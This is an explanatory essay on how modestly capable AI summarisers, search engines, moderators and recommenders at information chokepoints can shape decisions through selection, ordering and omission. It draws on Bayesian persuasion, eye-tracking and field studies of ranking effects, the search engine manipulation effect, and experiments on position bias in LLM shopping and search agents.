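# Risks from modestly capable AI positioned at information chokepoints

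## What is an information chokepoint, and why would a weak AI matter there?

An information chokepoint is a point that much of the information on a subject must pass through before it reaches the people who act on it, and that is hard to bypass. A newspaper's wire desk, a search engine and a minister's private office can all be chokepoints. AI systems now operate at many such points, where they condense documents, rank search results, take down posts and fill feeds. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns systems that would be dangerous because they are very capable, but a system can also matter because of its position, which it can occupy with very little ability.

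Suppose a town councillor receives 400 emails about a plan to reroute a bus. She has one evening to read them, so she has her mail program sort them by topic and summarize them in half a page. Eleven of the emails come from hospital workers on the night shift, who would lose their only bus home. The program includes only the most common points, so it leaves theirs out. Every sentence in the summary is true, but the councillor votes the next day without having heard of the problem.

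### The terms

The mail program is an intermediary, a system between sources and readers that determines what gets through, in what order or in what words. Many intermediaries are not chokepoints. The mail program would not have been one if the councillor had also held a public meeting, where the hospital workers could have told her themselves. The word "practical" in the definition matters because the full messages were one click away all evening, but she had no time to read 400 emails. Whether an intermediary is a chokepoint therefore depends on the reader and the matter. A search engine may be a chokepoint for a patient looking up a drug's side effects but only a convenience for the pharmacist.

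A modestly capable system can sort, classify or condense text, but it can't plan, deceive or out-argue people well enough for those abilities to be alarming in themselves. Examples include a spam filter and a small language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) that can only shorten emails well. The systems at the largest chokepoints today are often more capable. Google, for example, builds its search summaries on its Gemini models, which can do far more than condense web pages. But producing the summaries mostly involves condensing web pages, and a weaker model could do that with similar control over what people get to read.

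Reach is the number of people, or the importance of the decisions, that depend on an intermediary. The councillor's program had only one reader, so its reach depended on the importance of her decisions. A general's intelligence digest also has few readers, and some scenarios in which an intermediary contributes to a catastrophe depend more on readers like the general than on large audiences.

Slant is a systematic difference in what an intermediary shows that favours one side, measured against a stated baseline. A single slip is not slant, and slant need not be intentional. People will disagree about the baseline. If the half page gave equal space to both camps in the bus dispute, it would have no slant against a baseline of equal treatment, but it would lean towards the plan's supporters against a baseline of proportion, because opponents wrote 60% of the messages. Neither baseline is obviously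 right, so a claim of slant is hard to check unless it names one.

### Four positions

A summariser controls wording and omission. People read its text before the original or instead of it, so its choice of verb can change how a dispute looks, and leaving out a fact can keep readers from ever seeing it. An essay on AI as a "social technology", from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, helps to explain which facts go missing. It describes language models as machines for making "coarse-grainings", compressed pictures of a large body of material that keep the main features and ignore most of the detail. The essay points out that a statistical model that does well on average does worse in rare situations as a result, including those of small groups and of people who seldom appear in its training data. The eleven hospital workers would be such a case, and the model may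 give no signal that it has reached one.

Search engines hold a different position, that of the search intermediary. When a user asks a question, the system selects which pages are candidates for an answer and decides which come first. Every page may still be in the results, but some may be ranked so low that users are unlikely to see them.

A moderator controls whether readers see a post at all. Platforms run classifiers, programs that sort posts into permitted and forbidden, and then remove or hide the forbidden ones. Readers can scroll past a badly ranked list or open the document behind a summary, but they can't scroll to a post that has been removed.

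A recommender, such as one that runs a social media or video feed, chooses and orders items for each user without waiting for a question. The Knight essay describes this as matching a coarse-grained description of the user with a coarse-grained description of the available content. Because users haven't asked for anything in particular, they have no expectation that would let them notice something is missing.

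Real products combine these positions. A search page with an AI summary at the top is both a search intermediary and a summariser, and a social network moderates the same posts that it recommends. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes South Korea's Naver as offering search and news aggregation in a single environment. The mix can also change from one query to the next. According to the same chapter, Google withholds AI summaries from some news queries, especially on breaking stories, and shows a row of original reports instead. More contextual questions about the same events can still bring up a summary. A person who asks two questions about one war may therefore get a ranked list for one and an AI-written paragraph for the other, because of a Google product decision that she probably knows nothing about.

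### Capability and position

A system can have influence because of what it can do, such as argue better than people, plan over long periods or break into computers, or because of what has to pass through it. A rough way to tell capability from position is to imagine replacing the councillor's summariser with a crude rule that forwards the twenty most recent emails and hides the rest. The rule has no intelligence, but it would still determine what she knows, so the influence belongs to the position. A highly capable debating system on a website that nobody visits would influence no one.

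The Knight essay goes further and rejects the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents. It compares them with markets and bureaucracies, which also compress a complicated world into prices, categories and statistics, and which rearranged power between social groups without having any intentions. The essay is also sceptical about artificial general intelligence, but the point about position holds whether or not such a system is ever built, because even a census category can harm the people it fails to count.

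*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also emphasizes position, but starts from a nearly opposite view of AI. It argues that the law should treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, because of their "structural position and societal impacts" rather than consciousness or any human quality. The paper limits this claim to advanced systems, but several of its examples, such as screening job applicants, deciding on loans and curating flows of information, are jobs that quite ordinary software has done for years. The argument therefore seems to cover weaker systems than intended. For an intermediary, the disagreement over whether AI is an actor or a social technology mainly concerns who should answer for a slant, and much less whether the influence exists.

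Capability helps an AI reach an information chokepoint, because people adopt tools that work, but they mostly want those tools to be fast. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a survey that Simon and two colleagues carried out for the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. Of those asked why they use AI, 64% chose a faster and easier answer, and only 21% said that it gives them more reliable information than other sources. An AI can evidently gain a large readership by saving people effort, without first convincing them that it has good judgment.

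### A way of counting

For comparing cases it helps to split influence into three factors:

influence = people reached × share who rely on the intermediary × average shift per person

This is a way of counting effects, not a claim about how people behave. "Shift" means the change in the probability that a person holds some view or makes some choice, so a one-percentage-point shift changes the view or choice of, on average, one in every hundred people who rely on the system.

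A mildly slanted search summary that shifts 100 million readers by one point would have a larger total effect than an extraordinarily persuasive chatbot that shifts 100,000 users by 20 points.

| Case | People reached | Share who rely on it | Average shift | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild summary, everyone relies on it | 100,000,000 | 100% | 1 point | 1,000,000 |
| Mild summary, one reader in ten relies on it | 100,000,000 | 10% | 1 point | 100,000 |
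| Persuasive chatbot | 100,000 | 100% | 20 points | 20,000 |

If all of its readers rely on it, the summary sways fifty times as many people as the chatbot. It sways more people than the chatbot as long as more than 2% of its readers rely on it. A test of persuasive power would flag the chatbot but not the summary.

Multiplying reach by average shift can mislead. If the true average shift is zero, the product is zero however large the reach, and an ordinary experiment could easily fail to distinguish a one-point shift from zero. The factors also depend on one another. People who rely on a single source for a subject may know least about it and so shift most, or they may barely care and never act on what they read. Opposite slants cancel in the average, even though each has changed some people's views. A few thousand changed minds in a close race would affect the result, while a million spread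 over safe constituencies might not. For readers like the councillor, one has to estimate how much the decision mattered, because counting people is useless.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an information chokepoint predates computers. During the Second World War, the psychologist Kurt Lewin studied how to change what American families ate. He observed that food reached the table through channels such as the shop and the garden, and that at certain gates along each channel somebody decided whether to let it through. Anyone who wanted to change a family's diet had to influence this gatekeeper, usually the housewife, and could mostly ignore the rest of the household. In 1947 Lewin remarked that news also travels through channels with gates.

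David Manning White took up the remark in *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950). He persuaded the wire editor of a small-city newspaper in the American Midwest, whom he called Mr. Gates, to keep every agency story he rejected during one week and write down why. Mr. Gates used about a tenth of what came in. He rejected some stories for lack of space and others because he personally considered them dull or propaganda. His readers had no way of knowing about the stories he left out.

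Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to search engines in *Shaping the Web* (2000). They examined how engines find, index and rank pages, and argued that each step favours some kinds of site and excludes others, partly by design and partly by accident. They doubted that competition would fix this, because users who do not know what an engine has left out cannot choose a better one.

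The word "chokepoint" is common today largely because of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argued that global networks tend to develop a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch the traffic or cut off an opponent. One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, which shut out Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. An information chokepoint is a broader idea than theirs, which relies on deliberate exclusion. It can also reorder or reword what it lets through, and can do so without anyone intending it.

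In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar described algorithmic intermediaries as systems that both carry and shape the relations between people. He argued that whoever runs such a system exercises a kind of governing power and has a moral duty to justify it.

The AI systems of the 2020s differ from Mr. Gates mainly in scale and uniformity. One model that serves a hundred million readers can repeat the same blind spot for all of them, whereas Mr. Gates's paper had rivals whose editors had different blind spots. White could also ask Mr. Gates for his reasons.

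### How much passes through AI intermediaries

Surveys can measure the first factor, reach, and give some indication of the second, reliance. Measuring the average shift requires experiments, such as those on slanted search rankings.

AI summaries in search have the widest reach of the newer systems, at least in the United States. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, in which 77% of US adults said they saw such summaries at least sometimes. 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier, though Eddy allows that some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. The figures are similar abroad. In Simon's survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI answer in a search engine during the previous week.

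OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products, of which ChatGPT is the best known. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Adding these totals would be misleading because one is weekly, the other is monthly, and many people use both. Chatbots have not replaced search engines so far. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years and credited the company's AI investments (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). However, Simon found that people who turn to AI for information say they use search engines less.

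Only a small part of this use is for news. In Simon's data, weekly use of AI to get information of any kind rose from 11% in 2024 to 38% in 2026, while use for news rose from 3% to 9%. The Reuters Institute's chapter on chatbots, which covers more countries, puts weekly use for news at 10%, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. In the United States, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and that 65% never do.

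Older intermediaries still carry far more news. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults at least sometimes get news through a search engine, often to learn more about a story or check whether it is true. Recommenders have an even larger share in many places. The *Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026), based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that social media and video networks had overtaken both television news and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news.

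Reliance is harder to measure, because people who see a summary may not read it. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they ever read the summaries at the top of search results and 30% said they did not. Some readers do stop at the summary. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed searches from March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary were less likely to go on to other websites than people who did not.

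The Reuters Institute chapter reports that across 27 markets, 4% of respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These percentages are of all respondents, and only 9% use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users say they always or often open the source. People tend to overstate how much they read, but the figure still suggests that many users don't depend blindly on the chatbot. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news.

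The evidence on trust is also mixed. In Simon's survey, 75% of those who ask AI factual questions trusted the answers. But in Haner's, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they run into inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

Reach also varies greatly by subject, which total usage figures don't show. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported on October 23, eleven days before the vote, that only 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the elections. A slant in what chatbots wrote about the candidates would have reached few voters directly, however many people used them for other tasks. The summary at the top of a search page had a far larger potential audience on the political queries where the search engine displayed one.

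## How can choosing and ordering information sway people without any persuasion?

An intermediary can change what people decide by selecting which true reports reach them and by putting some items where they are more likely to look. It doesn't have to argue for anything or say anything false. Economists have an exact model of how much selection alone can change decisions. Placement is easier to study in the field, and researchers have measured its effects on search pages, hotel sites, cable television and ballot papers.

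### A rule that doubles the convictions

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the model with a story about a prosecutor and a judge. "Persuasion" in the title means changing what someone does by controlling what they learn, and involves no rhetoric.

The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

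If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with a deliberately blunt investigation, which always reports "guilty" for the guilty and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get a "guilty" report, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the judge's belief after such a report:

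P(guilty | "guilty" report) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

That is just enough, so she convicts 60 of the 100 people even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent. If she needed slightly more than 50%, the prosecutor could switch to an investigation that flags 29 innocent people instead of 30.

The judge makes no error of reasoning. She knows the rule and why the prosecutor chose it. Her beliefs are also right on average. She is certain the defendant is innocent 40% of the time and thinks guilt is 50% likely the other 60%, which averages to the 30% she started with (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Bayes's rule fixes that average but not how her beliefs spread around it, so the prosecutor can choose a rule that brings as many cases as possible to exactly 50%, the point where she convicts.

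The reports don't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. If she had ignored them and acquitted all 100 defendants, she would have been right about the 70 who were innocent. With the reports, she is right about 40 innocent defendants and 30 guilty ones, which is also 70.

The prosecutor can get only a limited share of defendants convicted. If the judge convicts once her belief in a defendant's guilt reaches some threshold, the maximum share is her starting belief divided by that threshold, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% in the story. If she required 90% certainty, she would convict at most a third of defendants, barely more than the 30% who are guilty. If she required 50% certainty but started out thinking that only 10% were guilty, she would convict at most 20%. Selection therefore has the most power over people who are near a decision and don't ask for much proof.

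To detect this kind of influence, a researcher has to look at what people do. A survey that asked the judge how likely guilt was, before and after the reports, would show no change on average, even though the verdicts had changed completely.

### Readers who don't know the rule

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example chooses a reporting rule in advance and follows it whatever it turns up, without ever arguing. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this is a strong assumption about people, who may be tempted to bend a rule when a case goes badly. They think it holds roughly where the law requires disclosure, or where an institution publishes its procedure, as when a school adopts a coarse grading scale. Software that applies one rule to every document fits the assumption rather well, and applying the rule takes little intelligence. The program must be able to tell the two kinds of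 case apart and err in only one direction.

The assumption that the judge knows the prosecutor's rule is much less realistic for an information chokepoint, since hardly anybody who uses a search engine or reads an AI summary could say how it selects information. If the judge doesn't know the rule and takes every report at face value, the prosecutor can report "guilty" for all 100 defendants, and the judge will convict them all. Her average belief that a defendant is guilty rises from 30% to 100%, which could not happen if she knew the rule.

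A smaller misunderstanding can also do harm. Suppose the judge believes the investigation wrongly flags one in ten innocent people, when it actually flags three in seven. After a "guilty" report, she calculates the probability of guilt as 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 81%, although the true figure is still 50%. She would therefore convict 60 people out of 100 even if she required 80% certainty. If she had known the rule, the prosecutor could have won at most 37 or 38 convictions.

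Experience offers some protection. A judge who hears hundreds of cases would eventually notice that 60% of reports are "guilty" when her assumptions predict 37%, but a patient who looks up one drug once has nothing to compare. The sender can also lose influence when people don't know the reporting rule, because a judge who suspects that the prosecutor flags everybody will learn nothing from his reports and will acquit. The public likewise loses good information when it wrongly distrusts an honest intermediary.

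Not knowing the rule probably matters most when information is left out. The councillor's mail program dropped any point made in fewer than one message in twenty, so it left out the night-shift workers, who had sent 11 of the 400 messages. If she had known the rule, she would have realized that small groups might have complaints that weren't in her half-page summary, and she might have asked. Since she didn't know, she took the lack of complaints in the summary to mean that nobody had a problem.

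### People have to look before they can choose

Most intermediaries give no verdicts. They present a list and leave the choice to the reader, who in practice looks at only part of it. Researchers on web search describe this with the examination model:

P(click at rank r) = P(look at rank r) × P(item appeals once seen)

A search result's rank affects how many people look at it, and its content affects how many of those people click. Suppose 1,000 residents search for the bus plan, and the results include two equally good pages, one from the transport authority and one from the hospital workers' union. Each page would get a click from 30% of the people who looked at it. If 90% of residents look at the first result and 20% look at the sixth, the page in first place gets 270 clicks and the page in sixth place gets 60. If the pages switched places, their click counts would switch too. The order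 changes how many residents click on each page without giving them an argument, changing their opinion of either page, or stopping them from scrolling.

With these invented but not outlandish figures, quality can't make up for a bad position. A page in sixth place that appealed to everyone who saw it would get 200 clicks, still fewer than the mediocre page at the top. Because clicks equal the number of viewers multiplied by the page's appeal, better pages also lose more clicks when they are demoted. A page with 30% appeal loses 210 clicks when it moves from first to sixth place, while one with 10% appeal loses only 70. *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) found this pattern in online product lists, where position mattered more for the products that buyers valued more.

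Clicks are also poor evidence of quality if position helped to produce them. An engine that learned from the raw counts in the example would rate the first page more than four times as good as the sixth and keep it on top. Search engines use clicks to adjust their rankings, so a page that gained an early lead by accident could keep it unless the engine corrects for how often people looked at each result.

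### What eye-tracking found

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) recorded the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The aim was to distinguish the results students looked at from the ones they chose. In the first round, which had 29 usable recordings, the students mostly read from the top down. Their attention dropped sharply after about the sixth result, where the screen ended and they had to scroll.

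In a second round, the researchers secretly varied the order of the results. Some participants saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected anything. Independent judges, who did not see Google's order, rated how promising each result's title and extract looked. The following counts for the top two results combine the normal and swapped pages.

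| Judges' rating of the two results | Pages where only the first was clicked | Pages where only the second was clicked | Neither or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First looks better | 34 | 2 | 28 |
| Equally good | 20 | 4 | 55 |
| Second looks better | 15 | 9 | 32 |

When two results were equally good, participants chose the first five times as often as the second. They chose it more often even when the judges thought the second was better. The simple examination model can't explain this, because people had looked at the two results almost equally often. Joachims and colleagues attributed it to the students' trust that Google had placed the better result first. Such trust is reasonable, since the engine is usually right, but it means that rank affects both factors in the formula. People see a high-ranked item more often, and they also think better of it once they have seen it.

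Participants who got the upside-down list did notice something was wrong, in that they read more of the results and clicked further down the list. The average rank of their clicks rose from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have risen to about 8.3 if they had kept choosing the same pages, so their clicks shifted only about a quarter as far as they needed to. They also made fewer clicks per search, 0.64 instead of 0.80.

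This second round had only 16 participants with usable recordings, all of them students, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction of the effect is more secure. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), which shares several authors with the Cornell study, reported the same strong pull towards the top results. It also found that people examined a bad ranking more closely, but that this did not fully make up for the bad order. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) placed the page that people needed at different positions on the first page of results. When it was low down, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially if they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular site.

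In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the three conditions in Germany in 2016 with 25 students. The result Google ranked first drew about 80% of first clicks when it was shown at the top, 55% in second place, and still 50% at the very bottom. Position was a better predictor than relevance of where participants looked, but relevance was a far better predictor of what they clicked. Many of these students were training to be librarians, and they rated the relevance of the results themselves after choosing, which may have brought their ratings into line with their clicks. Those with the reversed list also spent 37.6 seconds on each results page, against 16.5 seconds for those with the normal one, and a person with one evening for 400 emails doesn't have that extra time.

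A slow link can steer people away from an item, as a low rank does. *Loading… loading… The influence of download time on information search* (Smith, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which about a hundred students had five minutes to learn as much as they could from six short videos. Some videos took 30 seconds to load, while others started at once or after two seconds. The students tended to abandon or avoid the slow videos, even though a test on all six was coming. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, where the loading times differed less. An outside observer who checked only the order of a list would miss this kind of steering.

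### Order and defaults in the field

People booking a hotel are spending their own money, so they have more reason than students in a laboratory to care which page they open. Their behaviour supports the simpler version of the examination model. *The Power of Rankings* (2018), by the economist Raluca Ursu, used data from the travel site Expedia, which had listed hotels in random order for some of its visitors. Travel sites normally put their best hotels first, so without random ordering nobody can tell whether customers are responding to the rank or to the hotel. Ursu kept about four and a half million of the nearly ten million observations, after discarding, among other things, searches with implausibly high recorded prices.

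A hotel's rank strongly affected whether people clicked on it to see the details, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked. The contrast with the Cornell students makes sense, because a searcher who sees two lines of text has little to go on except the result's rank, whereas a traveller who has opened a hotel's page can judge the price and photographs for herself. INFORMS's *Do we really buy those 'Top-Rated' deals when we shop online?* (2018), the journal publisher's account of the research, points out that a good order also benefits buyers by saving them searching. But buyers' sound judgement doesn't help the hotel at the bottom of the list if they never open its page.

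Experts are also influenced by the order of a list. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, emails a list of new papers to thousands of economists each week. The order used to depend on administrative accidents unrelated to quality, which gave Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues a natural experiment for *It's Good to Be First* (2017). Papers at the top of the list received about 30% more views and downloads, and their citations over the following two years rose by about the same proportion. Citing a paper is a professional judgement, often made long after the email arrives, so the effect of the order was lasting. The last paper on the list also did somewhat better than those just above it, as one would expect if some readers skim the beginning and the end. The organisation later began to shuffle the order separately for each recipient, which spreads the advantage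 of a good position across all the papers without changing how carefully people read the list.

Voters can see every name on a ballot, but the order of the names still matters when they know little about the candidates. California uses a randomly drawn alphabet to order the names and rotates the order between districts. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used the state's elections from 1978 to 2002 to estimate the effect in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008). In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect for major-party candidates. In nonpartisan contests, where voters have no party labels to guide them, it added about three percentage points to a candidate's vote share. In primaries, where all the candidates share a party, major-party candidates gained one to three points, and some minor-party candidates doubled their small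 share of the vote. An effect measured in an obscure contest would therefore badly overstate the effect of the same position in a well-known one.

The order of cable television channels can affect how people vote by changing what they watch. The channel number of Fox News, a conservative news network, varies between American towns, largely for historical reasons, and people flicking through channels come across low numbers more often. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu checked that the numbers were unrelated to local traits that predict voting, then compared towns. Where a lower number led people to watch an extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week, the Republican share of the vote among them rose by about 0.3 percentage points. The programmes did the persuading, but the cable company's numbering helped determine who saw them. Separate experiments are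 needed to measure how the order of results on a single search page affects opinion.

A default is an extreme case of order, since it puts one option in use before the person has looked at any. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested defaults on American desktop users in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). When they made Google users actively choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that most people were with Google because they preferred it. But when they changed the default to Bing, many users never changed it back. A third of those who were paid to try Bing for two weeks also chose to keep it. People did prefer Google, but partly because they had a low opinion of an engine they had hardly used. A company that controls the default decides which engine people experience, and that experience partly shapes their preferences. This suggests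 that, at an information chokepoint, giving people a single on-screen chance to choose freely between intermediaries may change very little.

### When the reader is an AI agent

People increasingly have AI agents read lists for them. These agents are language models that can take actions such as running searches, opening pages and buying things. Because an agent can read a whole list without tiring, an item's position might matter less to its choice. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared people and language models choosing from lists in random order, and the people favored early positions far more than most of the models did.

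*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants and building contractors, whose agents reply with offers. When a search returned three identical businesses, the strongest models tested chose each about equally often. But Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, favoured the third, choosing it two-thirds of the time when the businesses were contractors.

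The order in which offers arrived, however, did affect the choice. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. Two models, in some conditions, accepted the first offer every time. Even the least affected model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, took the first offer four and a half times as often as the third when hiring contractors. In such a market, a business would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices, and whoever controls how fast messages travel could favour one business without changing the list.

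Stronger models also had large position biases on a page laid out like an ordinary web shop. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random, varied prices, ratings and labels, and recorded what three models bought. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of being chosen about fivefold, from 4.5%. For Claude and GPT-4.1, being in the top row instead of the bottom one offset roughly a doubling of the price.

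Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. Replacing the page with a plain text list also did little, so the visual layout can't be the whole cause. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, which suddenly changed which sellers it favored even though the shop and its products stayed the same.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent showed a smaller bias, choosing the first option presented in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The figure rose to about 65% when little else distinguished the products, just as ballot order matters most in obscure contests.

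These agents were all shopping, but Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including much newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions of fact. To keep the models from relying on memory, they generated small fictional worlds with invented people, dates and documents. The agent's search returned one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was neutral. The agent could search or open a document only three times in total before it had to answer. The researchers changed only the order of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers.

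Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to establish even the direction of the effect. But when the models received all the evidence at the start and didn't have to search, order had no detectable effect on nine of them. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that order matters more when a model has to search. If it does, that would help explain why some tests of AI readers find almost no position bias while others find a great deal. An agent that must decide what to open on a tight budget is in much the same situation as a hurried person.

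Xiao and Yu also recorded which documents each agent opened. With the wrong document on top, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but gave it in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. This pattern fits the examination model. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in nearly every trial and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those cases. An instruction to read more before answering might reduce Opus 5's position bias, but it is less likely to help GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already reading the right document.

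## Can biased search rankings change opinions and votes?

The order of search results affects which pages people open, but reading a one-sided page doesn't necessarily change a person's opinion. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether biased rankings also change opinions. SEME is the shift in opinion or voting preference after a search whose ranking favours one side. In five experiments with 4,556 people, they found large shifts among Americans choosing between politicians they knew almost nothing about, and a much smaller shift among Indian voters during a real campaign.

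### The same 30 pages in different orders

Each of the first three experiments had 102 participants from the San Diego area. They read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had run against each other in Australia's 2010 election, and said which one they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle before voting again. Epstein and Robertson chose a foreign election because they wanted participants with no settled view. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 on average.

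Kadoodle offered 30 real web pages about the election, six to a screen. Independent raters had scored how strongly each page favoured Gillard or Abbott, and the researchers used the scores to arrange the same pages in three orders. One ran from the most pro-Gillard page to the most pro-Abbott page, another ran the opposite way, and the third favoured neither candidate. Each participant saw one order, chosen at random. Like other searchers, participants spent most of their time on the first screen, so those with the pro-Gillard order mostly read pages that favoured Gillard, even though they could reach the pro-Abbott pages in a few clicks.

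In the first experiment, all six results on the opening screen favoured the same candidate, and a quarter of the people shown a biased order noticed the bias. The researchers then tried to hide it. In the second experiment they swapped the fourth result with the twenty-seventh, and in the next they swapped the third with the twenty-eighth, so that a page favouring the other candidate appeared higher on the opening screen. Nobody in that last experiment showed any awareness of bias, yet votes still moved towards the favoured candidate.

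Epstein and Robertson counted participants as aware of the bias only if they said something about the rankings had bothered them and then described it in words that pointed to bias. Asking about bias directly would have suggested the answer. But someone who noticed the bias and didn't mind it would count as unaware, and Epstein and Robertson accept that they probably missed some people who noticed it.

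The fourth experiment repeated the third, including the mask, online with 2,100 people from across the United States. For the fifth, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided, English-speaking Indians who had not yet voted in the 2014 general election. Each saw results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

### What "vote manipulation power" measures

Epstein and Robertson report their results as vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase, after a biased search, in the number of participants who prefer the favoured candidate:

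VMP = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

In the US online experiment, 700 people saw search results ranked to favour Gillard and 700 saw results ranked to favour Abbott. Before searching, 701 of the 1,400 preferred the candidate their results would favour (317 in the Gillard group and 384 in the Abbott group). After searching, 961 did (489 and 472).

VMP = (961 − 701) / 701 = 37.1%

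Shift in share of the vote = (961 − 701) / 1,400 = 18.6 percentage points

Both lines describe the same net gain of 260 people. The VMP is twice as large because its denominator is the number of people who originally supported the favoured candidates, about half the sample, instead of the whole sample. A VMP of 37% therefore does not mean that 37% of these voters changed their minds.

| Experiment | People with a biased order | Preferred favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Shift | Showed no awareness |
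|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 points | 75% |
| San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 points | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 points | 100% |
| US online, stronger mask | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 points | 91.4% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 points | 99.5% |

The San Diego groups were so small that the differences between them may be chance.

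In *Watching the watchers*, an article for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that VMP adds up gains from rankings that favour opposing candidates, whereas a real manipulator would favour only one. VMP can also exceed 100%. In her example, each of three groups of 600 people sees rankings that favour a different candidate, whose supporters in that group increase from 200 to 420. The VMP is then 110%, although only 37% of the people have switched candidates.

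She also complains that Epstein and Robertson did not use the neutral group as a baseline. In the US online experiment, Gillard gained 44 of the 700 people in that group even though the ranking did not favour her, so people may have come to prefer her as they learned more about her. This drift of 6.3 points affects the candidates' separate results but not their average. Gillard gained 24.6 points when the order favoured her, while Abbott gained only 12.6 when it favoured him, but the drift raised her gain and lowered his by the same amount. Compared with the neutral order, the pro-Gillard ranking raised her support by 18.3 points and the pro-Abbott ranking raised his by 18.9, so the average is still 18.6.

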